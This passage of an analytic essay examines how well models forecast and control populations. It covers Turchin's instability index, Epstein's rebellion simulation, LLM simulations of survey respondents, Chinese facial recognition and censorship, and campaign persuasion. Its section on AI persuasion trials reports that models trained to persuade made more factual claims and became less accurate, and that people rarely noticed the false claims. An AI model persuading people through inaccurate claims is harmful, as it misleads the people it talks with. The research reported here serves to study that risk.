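World3 has a more basic limitation in predicting what people will do, because the modeller decides how many children people want. The model can show what would follow if everyone wanted two children, but not whether they will want two.

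### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin's structural-demographic model does try to predict when people will turn against their government. It builds on a theory of revolutions by Jack Goldstone, who later worked on the CIA-funded model of instability. Turchin multiplies three pressures to get an index of political stress:

$$\Psi = \text{mass mobilisation potential} \times \text{elite mobilisation potential} \times \text{state fiscal distress}.$$

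Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages fall behind the growth of the economy, when more people live in cities and when a larger share of people are in their twenties. Elite mobilisation potential rises when more people with money or degrees compete for the same number of powerful positions. State fiscal distress combines public debt with distrust of the government. If each of the three rises by half, the index more than triples.

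In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnant wages, inequality, a surplus of graduates and rising public debt. He also noted that American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. In the summer of 2020, millions of Americans protested after a police officer killed George Floyd, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in 2020 and reported that demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically over the decade in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

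Turchin deserves credit for making a public forecast ten years ahead, well beyond the range at which Tetlock's experts did little better than chance. But his forecast of "growing instability" is vague. He did not say how many riots would count, the index has no threshold for unrest, and the forecast includes no probability that anyone could score. If a forecast this broad would come true by luck half the time, its success can at most double the odds that the theory behind it is right.

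The fifty-year cycle is weak support too, because it rests on three peaks, and the one expected around 1820 is missing. Unrest may also have risen in so many countries at once because of something outside the index, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of smartphones. Turchin can answer that he forecasts the conditions that make unrest likely, not the events that trigger it. That describes his theory fairly, but it means a government could not have used it to prepare for a particular month. His group has since begun collecting data on many past crises, including some that governments defused, which should test the theory much better than another forecast about one country.

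### Epstein's rebels and police

Joshua Epstein's *Modeling civil violence* (2002) simulates a rebellion from the bottom up. It is an agent-based model, in which a program gives each simulated person, or agent, some rules and then lets them all interact. Epstein placed civilians and police officers at random on a grid. Each civilian has a level of hardship $H$ and a dislike of risk $R$, both random numbers from 0 to 1. All civilians agree on the government's legitimacy $L$, also between 0 and 1. A civilian's grievance is

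$$G = H(1-L).$$

She then looks around, counts the police officers ($C$) and the active rebels ($A$, including herself) within her field of vision, and estimates her chance of arrest as

$$P = 1 - e^{-2.3\,C/A}.$$

She rebels if $G - RP$ is greater than 0.1. Everyone moves to a random empty spot nearby, and each officer arrests one rebel he can see. The arrested rebel goes to jail for a random length of time.

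Suppose legitimacy is 0.8 and a woman has a hardship of 0.9 and a risk aversion of 0.3. Her grievance is 0.18. If she can see four officers and would be the only rebel, arrest is almost certain and $G - RP$ is about −0.12, so she stays quiet. If forty people around her are rebelling, her chance of arrest falls to 20% and $G - RP$ rises to 0.12, so she joins them. Granovetter took her threshold for joining as given, but in this model it depends on how many police she can see.

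The simulated country is calm for long periods, then erupts when angry civilians happen to gather where there are few police, even though hardship and legitimacy have not changed. Epstein also found that a sudden loss of legitimacy could set off a bigger outburst than a larger loss spread over many small steps. When legitimacy falls slowly, only a few people rebel at a time, and the police can jail them. A government that wanted to end a petrol subsidy might conclude that it should raise the price gradually.

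Epstein's model of uprisings supports only limited conclusions about real societies, because its hardship values come from a random number generator. He never claimed to forecast a real uprising, so there are no predictions to check. The model shows that a few simple rules can produce long periods of calm and sudden revolts. Other rules could produce the same pattern, and a government using them might reach different policy conclusions.

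In *FuturICT*, the physicist Dirk Helbing (2011) proposed joining many such models into a "Living Earth Simulator", fed by a worldwide network of sensors. Politicians could use it to try out policies, as engineers test aircraft in a wind tunnel. But he wrote that tightly connected societies offer very limited opportunities for control, and that simulating every individual in detail would be neither possible nor desirable. The European Union chose other projects for its large research grants in 2013.

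### Language models as survey respondents

A researcher can tell a language model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and repeat this with thousands of other descriptions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested how well this method predicts the results of real experiments. It used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which randomly chosen groups had read different messages before answering questions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as simulated Americans, then compared the groups to estimate how much each message changed the answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

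The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. It also did well on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, so it cannot simply have remembered the results. In 15 larger studies with 606 effects, its predictions correlated less strongly with the results, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

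A high correlation means that the model ranked the messages well. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice too large. GPT-4 exaggerated the effects by about this much, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. He also notes that its predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, so neither had reached the limit of what anyone could predict.

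The results are less impressive outside simple surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which supports such simulations, acknowledges that GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments, which observe what people do in real life, and with differences in how men and women, or different ethnic groups, responded. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but had trouble with ethnicity and social norms. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. A government would need to predict such interactions to know how a reform will affect different groups.

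### Copies of particular people

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and his colleagues tried to simulate real individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer questions as that person. In the study's best-known result, the simulations matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

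A revised version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives enough detail to put that number in context. The last column below divides each score by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

| How to guess a person's answers | Accuracy | Relative to the person's own consistency |
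|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.0% | 44% |
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone would therefore score 75% on the same scale as the impressive-looking 85%. The interviews still helped. Alone, they closed half of the gap between the accuracy of that simple method and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. Combined with survey answers, they closed two-thirds of it.

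Two hours of conversation gave the model a lot of information about what people would say, but did not improve its predictions of what they would do with money. Participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most detailed simulations were off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

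Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested copies of individuals more broadly. They built "digital twins" of people who had answered over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on 1,784 of these people and their twins. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for simulations given only basic facts such as age and politics, 73.4% for a model given no information about the person, and 62.9% for random answers.

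The twins were not reliable about averages either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. By the researchers' rough calculation, asking about ten people at random would come equally close. The twins also had an advantage on famous experiments. They strongly preferred the default option in a classic test but showed no such preference in a new one, probably because the classic result was in their training data.

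Several differences between the two studies could explain why Park and colleagues got clearly better results. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, an older model, although the newer models they tried did not help. Their questions were also deliberately new and varied, while the General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people talk about in a two-hour interview. A government that wants to test an untried policy is in a position more like Peng's.

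More training might help language models predict human behavior. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for studies outside the training data. Such models can still be limited by their data, which come from people who each answered alone.

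### People who react to one another

Suppose that 2% of a city's people will march against the government whatever anyone else does. Each additional percentage point of the population on the streets then persuades another $b$ percentage points to come out. The march stops growing when its size $m$, in per cent, satisfies

$$m = 2 + bm, \quad\text{so}\quad m = \frac{2}{1-b}.$$

The march grows to 3.6% of the city if $b$ is 0.45 and to 20% if $b$ is 0.9. A survey the day before would find the same 2% ready to march in both cases, because nobody has yet seen a crowd to react to. A simulation could reproduce every survey answer perfectly and still contain no information about $b$.

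The modeller could let the simulated people watch one another, but then the forecast depends on how strongly the language model makes them react. GPT-4 overestimated the effects of messages in experiments by roughly a factor of two. Nobody has shown that language models exaggerate the effect of seeing neighbours march to the same degree, but if they did, they would turn a real $b$ of 0.45 into 0.9 and predict a march more than five times too large. Colbaugh and Glass (2009), in *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I*, argue that forecasts often fail because they add up individual preferences and ignore how people react to one another.

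Simulated people also resemble one another too much. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of answers was 87% of the real spread for the most detailed simulations and 70% for those based on demographic facts. Unusual people start protests, and these simulations have too few of them. Suppose anger follows a bell curve and the first to march are those more than two standard deviations above the average. They make up 2.3% of the real population. In a simulation with the right average but 87% of the real spread, only 1.1% are that angry. With 70% of the spread, 0.2% are.

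In *Generative Agents* (2023), 25 language-model agents lived in a simulated village for two days, spread the news of a Valentine's Day party and got to know one another. The researchers measured how far the news spread and whether the behaviour was believable, but had no real village to compare the results with. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may become more and more alike in long simulations, and that a simulation of a real event may just reproduce accounts of it from the model's training data.

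### What would justify using one for policy

Researchers already apply simulated populations to policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) asks simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and lists other projects on basic income and vaccine hesitancy. It also cites the 85% figure from Park's study, but that figure measures how well a model copied Americans' answers to familiar questions, so it cannot show how well another simulation captures Canadians' views of a new strategy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes the general point that a simulation may work for one quantity and fail for another, so researchers have to check each quantity they want to estimate.

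Before a government uses a simulation to decide on its petrol subsidy, it should see forecasts the modellers published before similar reforms elsewhere, so that the results could not have been in the language model's training data. The forecasts should give figures for what people would do, such as petrol sales and the size of protests, as well as what they would tell pollsters. The simulation should also be more accurate than cheap alternatives, including a survey of a few hundred people, a group of good forecasters and the assumption that this reform will go like the last one.

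Even a good record of this kind would mostly show that the simulation can predict. To test whether it is right about what the reform *causes*, the government could end the subsidy first in some randomly chosen provinces and compare them with the rest. This would guard against the problem Lucas identified, of relying on patterns from an earlier policy. But it would be a poor test of the risk of a national uprising, because people in one province may behave differently when the whole country is angry.

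No government or company appears to have published a test like this for a population of language-model agents. Even so, Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a start-up based on Park's research, has raised $100 million, and that some of its competitors are valued at around $1 billion. Published checks have long existed for other kinds of forecast. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official economic forecasts, regularly reports on how wrong they were.

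Simulations are safer to use when researchers also survey real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends combining the two, so that real answers correct the simulated ones. How far this reduces the number of real people needed depends on the correlation $r$ between their answers and those of their simulated copies. Even with unlimited simulated answers, a survey needs at least $1-r^2$ times as many real people as it would without them to reach the same precision. A survey of 1,000 people would still need at least 640 if the correlation were 0.6, and at least 960 at the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found.

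## What surveillance, censorship and persuasion achieve

Governments and campaigns try to control real populations, and researchers have measured some of the results. Most of the evidence on surveillance and censorship in this section comes from China. The evidence on persuasion comes mainly from American elections and from trials in which AI systems discussed politics with people in Britain.

### Facial recognition and unrest

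The Stasi needed officers or informers to find out who had joined a crowd, but a camera with facial recognition can do it automatically. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether there is less unrest after Chinese police buy this technology.

"AI-tocracy" uses 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. The events were protests, public demands, and threats such as calls for a boycott. The paper also uses 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies, found among nearly three million government contracts. It compares prefectures, most of which consist of a city and its surroundings, from one quarter to the next.

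Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. Places with more unrest therefore tend to have more of the technology, so a simple comparison could hide its effect. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but does not depend on what the police have bought. They used a statistical program to select the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

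Let $W$ be how favourable the weather is to unrest and $A$ the amount of facial recognition the police have already bought, both in standard deviations from the average. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\text{unrest} = 0.92\,W - 0.23\,(W \times A) + \text{other terms}.$$

In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition technology, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

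The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest, so the result does not simply reflect local governments' liking for new technology. But only the weather was random, and police forces that buy a lot of facial recognition may also have improved in other ways that nobody measured. If protesters move to a neighbouring prefecture with fewer cameras, the national total will fall by less than expected from the local estimates.

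Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and their result doesn't show whether people became more content. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that AI cannot solve the dictator's dilemma, because systems trained on data from a frightened population learn from evasive and censored answers. This is a good objection to using AI to find out what people think, but it matters less for facial recognition, because the police can identify a marcher without knowing her opinions.

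### The protests against zero-COVID

For nearly three years, China's government tried to stamp out every outbreak of COVID-19 with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. On 24 November 2022, a fire killed people in a block of flats in Urumqi, Xinjiang, and many Chinese believed that lockdown measures had slowed the rescue. The protests that followed were the largest show of public dissent in years, according to International IDEA's *China* (2022), and some demonstrators called for President Xi Jinping to step down. Many held up blank sheets of white paper, and someone explained in a post from Shanghai, reproduced by CIVICUS Monitor, that there was no need to write anything on them.

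The discontent had been building in public. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2023* (2023) counted 48 protests against pandemic rules in September and October and 89 in November. In an essay on the protests, Thornton calls the discontent "neither unforeseen nor unpredictable". But no one could have known beforehand that a particular fire would set off protests in many cities within days.

Surveillance did not prevent these protests, although International IDEA notes reports that the authorities used it extensively to track down and arrest participants. This does not contradict *AI-tocracy*, in which the technology reduced the effect of bad conditions by a quarter and left the rest. The lockdowns were also a nationwide grievance, whereas the weather differed from place to place.

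The government's change of policy was even more surprising than the protests. On 10 November it relaxed some of the rules, but on 22 November officials were still promising that zero-COVID would continue. The main protests took place from 26 to 28 November. On 30 November the vice-premier in charge of the pandemic response hinted at a new approach, and by 8 December the policy was over.

The protests seem to have sped up a change of policy that was already under way. The shift had begun in early November, according to The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2022). In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, Pei (2023) also considers the protests secondary to other causes: the more infectious Omicron variant was spreading despite the restrictions, local governments were running short of money, and Xi no longer needed to avoid embarrassment before the party congress, which had ended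 in October. Pei thinks the crowds were too small to threaten the party but turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Deng Yuwen, a former editor of a party newspaper, likewise told the South China Morning Post that the protests had sped up the change. This explanation fits the dates best, though Pei has to infer from indirect clues that Xi made the decision at an unannounced meeting on 27 November.

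China's chief epidemiologist estimated that 80% of the population caught the virus in the weeks after the sudden exit, between early December and mid-January. Officials reported nearly 60,000 deaths in hospitals, which Pei believes was only a fraction of the true number. Hardly anyone had prepared, because local officials who stocked up on fever medicine or added hospital beds before the policy changed would have seemed to doubt the policy. The government could keep whole cities indoors for weeks, but it could not stop the virus and did not get the gradual exit it seems to have wanted.

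### What Chinese censors remove

A government can also reduce protests by making it harder for people to learn about them. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts first studied Chinese censorship by collecting more than 11 million social media posts and checking which ones disappeared. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, they concluded that the censors tolerated harsh criticism but removed mentions of large gatherings that the state had not organised. But they could study only what people had chosen to write, and could not see posts that a website had blocked before publication.

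They therefore ran an experiment, which King, Pan and Roberts (2014) describe in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. Assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 websites and wrote 1,200 different posts, according to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. The researchers decided at random which account would publish which kind of post, then checked which posts stayed online. They also set up their own social media site to learn from Chinese firms how a site censors its users.

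King's *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* found that websites routinely published criticism of the state and its leaders but were much more likely to remove posts about events that could bring people together to act, even when those posts supported the government. A threshold model, in which each person joins a protest once enough others have, explains why that could make sense. Someone who reads that her mayor is corrupt may already have suspected it, but if she reads that a thousand people are outside his office, she learns that she could join them. Published criticism can also help leaders in Beijing find out which local officials people hate.

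The experiment shows what the censors wanted to prevent, but not how many protests they prevented. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without censorship. The posts are more than a decade old, and the censors may be less tolerant of criticism today. King also reports that changes in what the censors remove can reveal the government's plans before it acts.

### Free access that few students used

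In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang tested what happens when people can get past the censors. They gave a randomly chosen subset of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool that opened blocked foreign websites. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit Western news sites, partly with small payments for answering quizzes about the news.

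Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. Students who had also received encouragement kept reading it after the payments stopped. Lantern, which summarises research on censorship, reports that they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only free access. When the experiment ended, 23% of the newly exposed students paid for access themselves.

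Reading the news also made them more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave the country. Across everything the researchers measured, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 56th. But students passed on little of what they had learned to others. Chen and Yang used their results to calibrate a simple model, in which censorship could survive even if many people gained access to an uncensored internet.

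The government therefore does not need a perfect firewall, because most people do not look for what is behind it. But its control depends on people staying uninterested. In 2022, Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues reported that the pandemic had led more people in China to get around the firewall, and that some of them also looked at sensitive political material unrelated to the virus. A crisis can therefore lead people to seek out censored information, as the quiz payments did, at a time when the government most wants their trust.

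### Why election campaigns persuade so few people

Politicians in democracies spend enormous sums trying to change people's minds. To find out whether this works, researchers randomly choose which voters will get a visit, a call or a leaflet, then compare their votes or stated preferences with those of voters the campaign did not contact.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 experiments on campaign contact and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own and reached the same conclusion. Both groups of voters in each experiment also saw advertisements and news, so the experiments measured only what one more contact added, at a time when most voters already knew which party they preferred. The results therefore do not show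 that campaigns as a whole have no effect.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact long before election day sometimes changed people's answers if researchers asked immediately afterwards, but the effect tended to fade before the vote. Campaigns could also persuade some people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign made a great effort to find the voters who would care. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the group Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and experience to choose whom to visit. Working America succeeded by trying something, measuring the result and adjusting.

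### Trials of AI persuasion

An AI system can hold millions of long conversations at once, which no campaign could afford to do with human staff. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and others, 2025) reports tests of what makes such conversations persuasive, using nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to what the model knew about each person added less than one percentage point, which suggests that detailed personal data would add little to a campaign's control over voters. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

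In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

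The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. In most groups, the best persuader could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
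| Best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

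The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This is strong evidence that AI can be better than trained people at raising small donations by text. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covered only persuading people to act against their own interests, so this result does not refute it.

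Most of the effect disappeared over the following months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies answered. Five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

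People may also be easier to persuade about policy proposals they have rarely thought about than about candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were closer to ten points in Canada and Poland, so how easily voters are persuaded about candidates depends on the country.

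### From one conversation to a whole electorate

The researchers paid people to take part in these conversations, but a campaign has to find people who will talk to its AI for nothing. Suppose that a country has 50 million voters and that 5% of them agree. If the AI shifts each of them by 12.9 points, the average opinion of the whole electorate moves by

$$0.05 \times 12.9 \approx 0.65 \text{ points}.$$

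The shift would be about 0.1 points by the follow-up survey. The AI could easily hold the 2.5 million conversations, but voters would have to spend more than 580,000 hours on them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

Talking to the same people again might increase the effect. If each conversation added 12.9 points and about 15% of the effect survived until the next one several months later, the total would level off at about 15 points just after a conversation and 2 points just before the next. Daily conversations could have a much larger total effect, or people could become bored and stop listening. These trials did not test which would happen.

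Participants also did not talk to two persuaders who disagreed. In a real campaign, the other side can use the same AI, and the effects may largely cancel out. The company that makes the AI could then have more influence than either side, because it can decide which positions its model will argue for. A campaign with much better AI than its rival would also have an advantage, but AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 points by the follow-up.

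The trials also treat each person separately, so they miss how people react to one another. In the earlier example of a city where 2% of people will march whatever anyone else does, suppose that an AI raises the 2% to 2.4%. If each percentage point on the streets brings out another 0.45 points, the march grows from 3.6% to 4.4% of the city. If each point brings out another 0.9, it grows from 20% to 24%. The same persuasion adds about five times as many marchers in the second case, and the persuader cannot tell beforehand which case applies. Changing people's opinions may also not bring them onto the streets. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

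### Preventing an outcome and bringing one about

Surveillance and censorship are best suited to stopping people from acting together. If a government can arrest the first few protesters or hide them from everyone else, it can prevent a larger protest without changing anyone's opinion or knowing how many others would have to protest before each person joined. *AI-tocracy* offers some evidence that this works, though the protests of 2022 show that it can fail when people in many cities share a grievance.

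Persuasion differs in that it can change what people want, at least a little and for a while. That may be enough to decide a close election. If a referendum would otherwise split 50.2% to 49.8%, a campaign that moves three voters in a thousand from the larger side to the smaller changes the result. This counts as control, but only because the law reduces everyone's opinions to a Yes or No on a fixed date. The same shift would not let the campaign choose how the country carries out the decision or how people react to it.

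Most of what governments want requires millions of people to do something, often for years. From about 1980 to 2015, China limited many couples to one child, using fines and sometimes forced abortions. It has allowed two children since 2016 and three since 2021, and it now encourages couples to have them. Births still fell, according to official figures, from about 17.9 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023.
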